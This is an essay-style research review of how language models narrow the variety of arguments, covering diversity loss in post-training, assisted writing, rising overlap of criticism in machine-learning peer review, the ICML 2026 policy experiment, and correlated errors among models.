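Models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text, and companies use much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to shared collections such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and to similarities in model design and later training. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) adds that predicting the next word favors common continuations over rare ones. Some models also train on text written by other models, which would pass habits from one company's products to another's. Jiang and colleagues suggested this as a possible cause but couldn't confirm it, because companies keep their training data secret.

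Later training narrows the range further. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate example answers. In preference training, they push it toward answers that people, or software standing in for people, rate more highly. Critics often blame preference training for the narrowing, since raters may dislike odd answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could check this on Olmo 3, a small open model, because its developers published a copy from each stage of training.

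They drew 16 answers to each prompt and used embeddings to measure how much the answers varied. One version of Olmo, fine-tuned on examples written by just two other models, lost 62% of its variety in fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. A second version, fine-tuned on examples from more sources, lost 38% and then 23%. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety, while versions that skipped both steps kept 93% on average. Preference training therefore reduces variety, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can cause most of the loss before preference training begins. *The One-Word Census* (2026) supports this finding. It asked 105 models to choose one answer from many equally good ones, and "oak" made up 95% of the answers to one question. In the models whose training stages were public, the largest shift toward the popular answers came during fine-tuning.

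Preference training may affect how similar models are to each other more than it affects the range of answers a single model gives. Qiu and colleagues followed Olmo 3 and another open model, Tülu 3, through the same training stages. The distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training.

Some of the decline in variety is harmless, because training also removes wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attributed only 38% of the decline to a narrower range of correct answers. Removing wrong answers doesn't explain the decline on a set of contested questions, where variety fell by 78% in the version that learned from two models.

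Preference training could also make argument collapse worse over time. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models. Reward models are trained on human preferences and score another model's answers during its training. All six evaluators favored essays with common main arguments over essays with unique ones, in 59% to 75% of debates. When a human and a model made the same main argument, five of the six strongly favored the model's essay.

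In this feedback loop, a model would produce several answers, the evaluator would score the common argument higher, and training would make that argument more likely. If people published the answers online, later models might learn from them too. Kim and colleagues did not train a model this way, so the loop remains a prediction. The evaluators may also have been right to favor common arguments, since an argument that several people reach independently could be better than one that only one person proposes.

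Users also make arguments more alike by asking similar questions, as when many commenters ask a chatbot what is wrong with the same post. Small differences in wording may not make the answers much more varied, since Jiang and colleagues found that reworded requests sometimes got answers with identical passages. Switching models adds more variety than asking the same model again. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* reports an average similarity of 0.857 between two answers from one model and 0.750 between answers from different models.

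### People writing with a model's help

The essays in *Argument Collapse* had no human co-authors. A person who works with a model can reject its suggestions and add their own ideas, so the effect on their writing should be weaker.

Early experiments found that people's writing became more alike when a language model helped them. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone or with a model. According to Inoshita and colleagues, the essays written with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were more alike in both vocabulary and content. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a model. According to Patel and colleagues, readers judged these writers' stories more creative and better written than those by unaided writers, but the stories also resembled one another more.

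With newer models and lighter help, the effect can be small. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analyzed short essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one assistant, or with two that had different roles. For argumentative essays, one of the two assistants focused on counterarguments and the other on logic and evidence. The assistants gave brief feedback, and participants had about five minutes per essay.

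The ideas of people who wrote alone had an average similarity of 0.735. With one assistant the average was 0.748, a small but statistically significant increase, and with two it was 0.737. Essay quality improved in both cases. The difference between one assistant and two was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), so the experiment doesn't establish that a second assistant reduces similarity. The two assistants were also different models with different instructions, so it's unclear which difference mattered. More participants felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one.

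When people write with a language model, how much their texts vary seems to depend on which part of the work the person does. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) split short-story writing into planning, drafting, reviewing and revising. They gave one of these steps to people and the rest to a model, and measured variety as one minus the average similarity between stories.

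| Who did the work | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| People did everything | 0.53 |
| People revised, model did the rest | 0.40 |
| People planned, model did the rest | 0.36 |
| People drafted, model did the rest | 0.28 |
| People reviewed, model did the rest | 0.21 |
| Model did everything | 0.19 |

People who only commented on the model's drafts added almost nothing to the variety of the stories. A human plan added much more, and most of that variety remained after two rounds of machine revision. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old, and novelty is valued in short stories in a way it isn't in technical arguments. But the difference offers some support for Neel Nanda's method of dictating a rough draft and editing what the model makes of it. A researcher who asks for a complete draft and then suggests improvements probably contributes less variety than one who dictates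 first, even if both spend the same amount of time.

Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly concerns style. Sourati and colleagues review studies that found writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. They warn of a loop in which people pick up patterns from models' writing and later models are trained on what those people write. This loop is plausible, but less varied style doesn't show that people's arguments are becoming more alike, especially since models can express the same idea in many different words.

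### What would carry over to a dispute about alignment

None of these experiments used debates about AI safety, and Kim and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to research writing. How well they transfer probably depends on the question. A dispute over which line of safety research deserves the most money resembles a *New York Times* debate, because it has many defensible answers and no quick way to check them. If several people asked different models whether monitoring a system's written reasoning will be enough to keep it under control, they might well all get the answer that monitoring is useful but needs other safeguards. That answer could be right, but repeating it throughout a discussion would not help anyone decide what to do.

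Similarity among arguments is less worrying when readers can check the answer, as they can with a proof. Readers can only partly check reviews of technical papers, since some criticisms are easy to verify and others are matters of judgment.

The evidence closest to alignment comes from a 2026 post about automated research by Wen and others on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the research ideas that models generated converged on a narrow set, even across different models and prompts. This suggests that technical subject matter doesn't prevent convergence, although here too the models were working without a human partner.

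Unlike the models in these experiments, safety researchers rarely start from a bare question. They bring notes, results and years of earlier argument, and they write for readers who have seen the standard objections many times, which should preserve variety. But the models in *Argument Collapse* reused many of the same supporting reasons even when they wrote from different people's perspectives, so a researcher with a new claim about deceptive models could still end up defending it with stock reasons.

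The arguments most at risk of being lost are specific ones that only one person would think of. These matter because a single counterexample can defeat a general claim about how an AI system will behave, and only one person may have run the experiment that produced it. Nobody has shown that such arguments are better on average, and many are surely worse. Researchers can reduce the risk by writing down their own reasons before they consult a model. Asking several models for varied objections afterward is a good way to catch common ones they missed.

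## What happens to peer review when reviewers use language models?

Conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because different readers notice different problems. If the reviewers get their criticisms from similar models, they may all raise the same complaint and miss a flaw that one of them would have caught without a model. Models could also make reviewers more generous or more severe. The evidence on both possibilities comes from peer review itself, mostly at the machine-learning conferences that publish technical safety papers, but almost none of it covers safety papers separately.

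### Do reviewers repeat each other?

*Twice-Told Critiques*, by Ilya Gusev, directly measures repetition in 299,168 ICLR reviews and in reviews from NeurIPS, ICML and five journal sources. The paper is also an example of LLM-mediated argument, since Gusev supplied the idea and outlined the experiments while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra wrote all the code and text.

Gusev had another model, GPT-6 Luna, read each review separately and list the problems the reviewer raised. Each entry had to describe one problem that needed one fix and quote the reviewer's words. Praise and neutral remarks didn't count. The model then received the lists for all the reviews of one paper, without the reviews, and grouped the entries that described the same problem. Two entries matched only if the same fix or reply could answer both. For example, a complaint that a paper tested only small models would match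 a remark that the benefits for larger models are unknown, but complaints about two different missing comparisons would not match.

Critique overlap is the number of problems that two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of problems in the two lists, and |A ∩ B| is the number in both. Suppose one reviewer lists 7 problems, another lists 8, and one problem is on both lists. Their overlap is 1/7, or about 14%. If a third reviewer lists only problems that the other two missed, the three pairs have overlaps of 14%, 0% and 0%, which average about 5%. Gusev averaged the overlaps for each paper and then averaged the results across papers.

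At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews became public in November 2026. Two reviews shared an average of 0.61 problems for the 2026 conference and 1.10 for the 2027 conference. Reviewers listed about as many problems as before, just over seven each, but a third review added an average of 5.46 problems that the other two had missed, down from 6.12.

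Although overlap nearly doubled, three reviewers of one paper still raised 19.0 different problems between them, about 5% fewer than the 19.9 a year earlier. That is the lowest count since at least 2020, but the 2024 figure was only slightly higher, at 19.4. Authors probably lost more criticism from having fewer reviewers than from the overlap. The papers in Gusev's samples had 3.9 reviews on average in 2026 and 3.1 in 2027, and a fourth reviewer would usually find several new problems. However, some late reviews may have arrived after Gusev collected the data.

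Overlap also rose at NeurIPS, from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.1% in 2025, and among accepted papers at ICML, from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026. At ICLR, the 2026 and 2027 figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because they come from reviews at the discussion phase, while the earlier figures come from final versions.

A language model made all the measurements, which is a weakness. In 218 reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, it found 96.7% of the criticisms that people had marked. There were no human labels for checking whether it grouped criticisms correctly, so Gusev had three other models repeat the whole procedure on a sample. Overlap on that sample ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on the model, but the rise at ICLR was at least seven percentage points with all four. When Gusev mixed together reviews of different papers, overlap was 0.2% or less, so the model was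 not just merging unrelated criticisms. The rise is probably real, but its size is less certain.

### Are language models the reason?

Gusev used MELD, a detector of LLM-generated text, to separate flagged reviews from the rest. It flagged 44.6% of the ICLR 2026 reviews and 62.7% of the 2027 ones. MELD catches nearly all reviews that a model wrote, but it also flags many that a model only polished.

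Some papers have an obvious flaw that every reviewer mentions, so a fair test has to compare reviews of the same paper. Gusev took ICLR papers with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews. Pairs of flagged reviews overlapped more than pairs of unflagged reviews, by 3.0 points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. The gap was 4.7 points at NeurIPS, 4.0 at ICML, and 5.4 in a similar analysis of the journals. The gaps were also positive everywhere with GigaCheck, a stricter detector, though the gap for journals was not statistically significant.

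Style can explain only part of the gap. Two reviews may be easier to match when a model has polished the prose of both. To test this, Gusev had a model rewrite two human reviews of each of 600 papers from before ChatGPT while keeping their points. Polishing the reviews raised their overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9.

MELD might also give high scores to reviewers who raise common complaints whether or not they use a model. Such reviewers would have existed before ChatGPT, so Gusev took the 45% of ICLR reviews with the highest MELD scores in each year from 2020 to 2023 and treated them as if MELD had flagged them. Pairs of these reviews overlapped 3.3 points less than other pairs in 2020, 1.2 points less in 2021–2022, and only 0.2 points more in 2023. High MELD scores were therefore not associated with repeated criticism until reviewers had ChatGPT.

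The growing number of flagged reviews still explains surprisingly little of the rise at ICLR, because overlap grew in every kind of pair.

| Pair of ICLR reviews | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flagged | 32.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One flagged | 46.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Both flagged | 21.3% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 27.5% |

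If each kind of pair had kept its 2026 overlap and only the mix of pairs had changed, the average would have gone from 12.0% to 12.6%. Almost all of the increase came from greater overlap within each kind of pair, especially pairs in which both reviews were flagged. Reviewers may have moved from polishing their own criticisms to asking a model for criticisms, or newer models may produce criticisms that are more alike. ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses", which might have led reviewers to focus on the same main problems. A 2023 change to the form appears to have raised overlap by about one percentage point.

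None of this shows that models caused the repetition. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. A hurried reviewer who uses a model might have listed the most obvious problems without one. Unflagged reviews are also an uncertain baseline, because a reviewer can take criticisms from a model and put them in their own words. Gusev speculates that this practice may explain why unflagged pairs also grew more alike. The LessWrong commenter who cared more about arguments than wording was worried about the same practice.

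Changes in what reviewers criticize are a better clue that models are supplying some of the ideas. According to Gusev's summary of a 2026 study by Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, LLM reviewers draw more than half of the weaknesses they list from a paper's appendix. In a sample of ICLR 2026 reviews, 11.3% of the weaknesses came from the appendix, and a year later 27.6% did. Human reviewers often skip appendices, and ICML doesn't require them to do otherwise, so using models only to polish reviews is unlikely to explain the increase. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of ICLR criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, but that may have more to do with authors, who can now use a model to tidy their prose before they submit.

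### Reviews that models write alone

Reviews written entirely by models show how far the narrowing could go. According to Gusev's summary, *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that model-generated reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. Resemblance can come from wording, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of Nature-family papers with 45 expert scientists, compared the criticisms themselves. Different AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers.

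The same study found that replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer hardly reduced the variety of criticism, because AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped heavily with one another's but not with human reviewers'. This supports adding one AI reviewer to a human panel. But reviewers who use models on their own initiative don't coordinate, and nobody limits each paper to one such reviewer. If 62.7% of reviewers submit reviews that MELD flags, and they decide independently whether to use a model, about two-thirds of papers with three reviews will have at least two flagged reviews.

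Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They compared human and AI-generated reviews from ICLR 2026 and had AI agents review papers from scratch. AI reviews of the same paper agreed with each other too much, and they also resembled reviews of other papers, which suggests that some of the criticism was generic.

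Comparisons of whole reviews can miss changes in content, though. Gusev used embeddings to measure the similarity between whole reviews of the same paper. It had been rising since before ChatGPT's release but barely changed between 2026 and 2027, when critique overlap rose most.

How much AI reviews vary also depends on how the system works. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system of several agents that searches the literature and questions the paper somewhat differently on each run. On its makers' measure of diversity, the system scored 0.31, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. The ranking needs an independent test because the makers chose the measure, and their own system did best on it among the AI systems. Still, the near-zero scores suggest that fine-tuning may leave reviews with very little variety.

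Training on machine-written reviews can make the narrowing worse. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) trained models on synthetic reviews and found that the models' ratings bunched together and their reviews of the same paper grew more alike. Models already trained on synthetic reviews were more susceptible to this effect when trained on them again. The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models. Still, any reviewing model trained on recent ICLR reviews will be learning partly from other models' output.

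### Do scores rise?

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2024) ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. On papers with both kinds of review, the AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. When an AI-assisted and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

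To see whether this affected decisions, they matched papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers that had none but shared all but one of their scores. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 might match a paper whose three human reviewers gave 6, 5 and 7. ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often. Among borderline papers, it accepted 73.6% of those with only human reviews, and the rate was 4.9 points higher for those with an AI-assisted review.

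These results are suggestive, but reviewers chose whether to use a model. Generous reviewers may be more likely to use one, or less experienced reviewers may be both more generous and more reliant on models. The evidence for the effect on acceptance is also only moderately strong (p = 0.024).

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, asked whether LLM-assisted reviewers are especially lenient toward LLM-assisted papers. They analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a model. Their initial results appeared to show favoritism. At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers 0.25 points higher.

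Comparing reviews of the same paper removed most of the apparent favoritism. LLM-assisted reviews scored LLM-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than human reviews did and other papers 0.24 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers, whether or not the papers were LLM-assisted. If another human reviewer had rated a paper 3 or lower, they scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points above the human reviews, but this gap vanished for strong papers. LLM-assisted papers benefited more because a larger share of them were weak. They made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated papers and 2.2% of the highest-rated. Some favoritism could remain, because the comparisons at each level of quality included few LLM-assisted papers and one analysis still found an effect for those of middling quality.

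Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, review papers without human help. Nearly all its ratings were 6 or 7 out of 10, whether the paper was good or bad. People who used LLMs to write reviews separated good papers from bad ones much better, so they were evidently adding their own judgment or asking the model to be more critical. Newer models may be better than GPT-4o at telling good papers from bad ones.

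Area chairs use models as well. Up to 49% of ICLR 2025's metareviews, in which area chairs explain their recommendations, showed significant LLM involvement. Given the same reviewer scores, papers with an LLM-assisted metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But when GPT-4o wrote metareviews alone, it accepted only 19.1% of papers, compared with 46.5% in the actual decisions, so the area chairs were not just copying a model's verdict. They may use models mostly to write up acceptances, which are easier to summarize, and explain rejections themselves.

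### A simulation with machine-written papers

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-REVAL* that model reviewers scored machine-written papers higher than human-written ones. They chose 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had models write papers on the same topics. The models predicted their experimental results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped the predicted gains at those in the matched human papers. In the revised version of the study, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro all scored the machine-written papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale.

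Human judges did not share this preference. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared 15 pairs of papers without knowing who had written them, with two judges per pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the machine-written one in 10, with three ties. The sample is too small to show that people generally prefer the human papers. The researchers had picked the pairs where the models most favored the machine-written paper, so the judges and the models would probably disagree less on a typical pair.

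Style may explain some of the models' preference. When an LLM polished 40% of the text of human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Baumann and colleagues also found that asking a model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. An author who knew a model would judge the paper could therefore improve its chances without improving the research.

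In the simulation, model reviewers gave lower scores to papers that exposed failures, risks or limitations, including studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), than to papers that proposed new methods, even when human reviewers had scored both the same. The gap was 0.31 to 0.48 points, depending on the model. Safety researchers write many papers of this kind, so model reviewers could put the field at a disadvantage. But the simulation began with only 100 human papers, and all its reviewers were models working without human help. Nobody seems to have checked whether human reviewers who use LLMs also give such papers lower scores.

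### The ICML 2026 experiment

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, got around the problem that reviewers choose whether to use a model by assigning some reviewers' rules at random. They worked with the organizers of ICML 2026, which had two policies:

- Conservative: reviewers could not use LLMs at any stage, apart from inadvertent use in ordinary tools such as spelling checkers.
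- Permissive: reviewers could use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, find its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and reviewers could state a preference. The experiment used those who would accept either policy. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative one. All reviewers of those papers had to follow the conservative policy, while papers that stayed under the permissive policy could have reviewers following either policy.

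| Average outcome | Moved to conservative | Left under permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length was clearly more than chance. Area chairs also rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length removed about half of that difference, so the area chairs may partly have been rewarding longer reviews.

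In a second comparison, the organizers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. These reviewers had no objection to either policy, and all their assigned papers allowed the permissive one. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were again longer, by 199 characters, but area chairs did not rate them higher. Across the two comparisons, the permissive policy made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer.

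Many reviewers broke the rules on LLM use. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one banned use, such as brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or parts of the review (16.2%), or identifying strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had a model check technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor banned. Reviewers who admitted questionable use often blamed their workload or said the boundaries were unclear.

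The true rates of rule-breaking may be higher, since the survey excluded the reviewers ICML had caught and penalized. In a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to the conservative policy, Pangram classified only 48.2% as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. Some people may have hidden their use of language models even in an anonymous survey, though Pangram also makes mistakes.

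Because so many reviewers ignored their instructions, the experiment measures the effect of being assigned a policy. That effect is smaller than the effect of using a model if policies change only some people's behavior. *The AI Review Lottery*'s 0.14 points would be about 0.08 on ICML's shorter scale. Pangram's figures suggest that the permissive policy increased AI involvement by about 13 percentage points. If each additional LLM-assisted review scored 0.08 points higher, the average under the permissive policy would rise by only 0.01 points (0.13 × 0.08).

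If the survey responses are accurate, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy used an LLM, 69 percentage points more than under the conservative policy. If LLM use raised scores as much as in *The AI Review Lottery*, that difference would raise the average score by about 0.05 points. The 95% confidence interval for the second comparison, −0.067 to 0.071, includes that increase, so the experiment can't rule out an effect this small.

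Moving from a ban on language models to limited permission made almost no difference to which papers ICML accepted. This result is useful to conference organizers, who can choose a policy but can't control what reviewers do in private. The experiment did not compare human judgment with a model's, because the permissive policy still banned reviewers from having a model evaluate the paper, and those who did so anyway may have done it under either policy.

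### How scores can stay level while criticism narrows

The ICML result is compatible with the rise in repeated criticism because scores and criticisms are different outcomes. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 3, 3 and 4 and raise 20 different problems. If two of them had consulted the same model, all three scores might have stayed the same while three of those two reviewers' points overlapped, leaving 17 different problems. The decision would probably be the same, but the authors would learn of fewer problems to fix, and the area chair would be less likely to hear about an unusual flaw.

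Something like this may have happened at ICML. In the year of the experiment, overlap among reviews of accepted papers was 3.2 points higher than in the year before. The conference had also changed its review form and ended a complete ban on LLMs, so the rise has several possible explanations. Kim, Deng and colleagues did not measure overlap, and the public records don't show which policy applied to each review. The organizers have that information and could test whether papers under the permissive policy got a narrower range of criticism.

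In Sharma and colleagues' data, LLM-assisted reviewers gave fewer harsh ratings and more middling ones. If a model raises some ratings and lowers others, the average may not change, but the ratings will be less useful for separating good papers from bad.

The findings on favoritism are harder to reconcile. Sharma and colleagues found little evidence that LLM-assisted reviewers favor LLM-assisted papers, while all three models in *LLM-REVAL* favored machine-written ones. Part of the difference is that the first study mostly concerned people who used models to help with papers and reviews, while the second had models write both alone. But Sharma and colleagues' GPT-4o reviews, which also had no human help, showed no extra leniency toward LLM-assisted papers among accepted papers. It is therefore still unclear whether fully automated reviewers favor machine-written work of equal quality. Settling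 this would require papers whose quality experts had judged independently.

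## How much does agreement count when people have consulted the same model?

Readers usually take a criticism more seriously when several reviewers or commenters make it than when only one does. Philosophers treat this as a question about testimony, meaning statements in which people vouch for claims that others can ask them to defend. Agreement between witnesses is evidence only to the extent that each might have said something different. This theory applies to any subject, including AI safety, but most of the measurements come from testing language models on questions with known answers. A few concern what models say about AI.

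### Why agreement needs independence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. It assumes that each member of a group picks one of two answers, that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that their votes are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

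*Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that voters can fail to be independent even if they never influence one another. Anything that affects several of them, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods, tends to make them right or wrong together. This applies to two commenters who have never met but have both asked Claude about the same paper.

Adding more voters doesn't correct a mistake they share. If a model misunderstands an experiment and most people who ask about it believe the answer, they will be right less than half the time on that question, and a larger crowd will be even more likely to get it wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) used more realistic assumptions to prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. Partly correlated agreement is therefore usually some evidence that a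 claim is true.

How much it is worth depends on what each person adds. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing the follower repeat it. Goldman showed why with Bayes' rule. If X and Y both believe a claim H, the strength of the evidence is

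[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

The second bracket is Y's contribution. It equals 1, meaning Y's agreement adds no evidence, if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Someone who repeats a random half of what a model says meets this condition, so their agreement adds no evidence.

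Suppose a model labels 80% of flawed experiments and 40% of sound ones as flawed. A reader who began at even odds should think an experiment 67% likely to be flawed once the model has labeled it that way. If a commenter repeats the model's criticism without checking it, the probability stays at 67%. If the commenter checks first, and typically repeats 90% of the model's correct criticisms but only 30% of its mistaken ones, then hearing the criticism repeated raises the probability to 86%. A person's agreement with a model they consulted is therefore still evidence, provided they would probably have noticed a mistake.

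### The effective number of opinions

The effective number of opinions is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as a larger set of correlated ones. For n opinions with an average correlation of r, it is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Score each opinion 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the chance that it is right. If the n opinions are independent, the share that are right has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of r between opinions multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent opinions whose average would have the same variance.

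| Average correlation r | Five commentators | Effective number | Most that any number of commentators could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 1 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 5 / 3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5 / 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, another 95 commentators would only raise the effective number from 1.7 to just under 2.

The r in the formula is a correlation between errors, so it measures whether people are right and wrong on the same questions, not how often they agree. Two experts who are almost always right will almost always agree, even if their rare mistakes are unrelated. Critique overlap, the share of problems that two reviews have in common, can't serve as r either, because it doesn't measure whether the criticisms are correct, and two careful reviewers working separately should both list an obvious flaw. Putting ICLR's latest overlap of 21.3% into the formula would count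 three reviewers as 2.1, but that number would be meaningless.

Few people copy a model every time. Suppose that each commentator adopts the same model's verdict with probability q and otherwise judges independently and just as accurately. Two commentators' verdicts are then correlated only through the cases where both copy, so the correlation r is q². If they copy half the time, r is 0.25 and five commentators count as 2.5 independent ones, while copying nine times in ten reduces that to 1.2.

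### Do different models make different mistakes?

If the commentators use different models, r falls to q² multiplied by the correlation between the models' errors. Different models make related mistakes, so using several of them does not fully restore independence.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models, even those from different companies, had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

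These rates of agreement can't go into the formula, but other studies have measured correlations that can. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared three models' stock picks.

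| Study | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | Stock picks | 0.96 | 1.03 of 3 |

Forecasting most resembles the AI safety questions that readers can't check, such as how future systems will behave. The usual error correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some of the correlation among the models' errors must also come from events that surprised everybody. The gap between models and people could therefore be smaller than these figures suggest.

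On the same items, Kohli found that groups of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as the models' answers. This comparison has a weakness too, since it counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human majority, even though some of the sentences were ambiguous. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' answers were still worth only 2.7 independent ones.

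Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's test, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered the effective number slightly. Several of these models are now old and their successors may differ, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect much more independence.

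Agreement still counts for more when commentators use different models. Five commentators who copy their model nine times in ten would count as 1.2 independent opinions if they all used the same model. If each used a different model, they would count as 2.2 with Kohli's correlation of 0.39, or 1.4 with the forecasting correlation of 0.77.

Consulting several models is more useful for finding ideas than for counting votes. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Pooling models also recovered more human arguments in the research on argument collapse. A researcher who asks several models about a proposal should therefore pay attention to an objection that only one of them raises, and shouldn't be very reassured when they all approve.

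### Do models lean one way on AI?

Shared errors do more harm when they all point in the same direction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk took the wording from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question.

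| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' median risk estimate is higher than the researchers', but their mean is lower, so their estimates aren't clearly higher or lower overall. The models' estimates lack the researchers' extremes. Five researchers picked at random might well include one who puts the risk near zero and another who puts it above 30%, while five people quoting chatbots would probably all say close to 10%. A reader could easily mistake that for a consensus. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread, but not nearly enough to explain why the researchers' answers varied five times as much.

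Newer models agreed more closely with one another, but their estimates were no higher. When offered four possible causes, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers. This is a central concern of technical AI safety but not the only one, and people who care more about misuse or competition between companies would get little support from a chatbot on this question.

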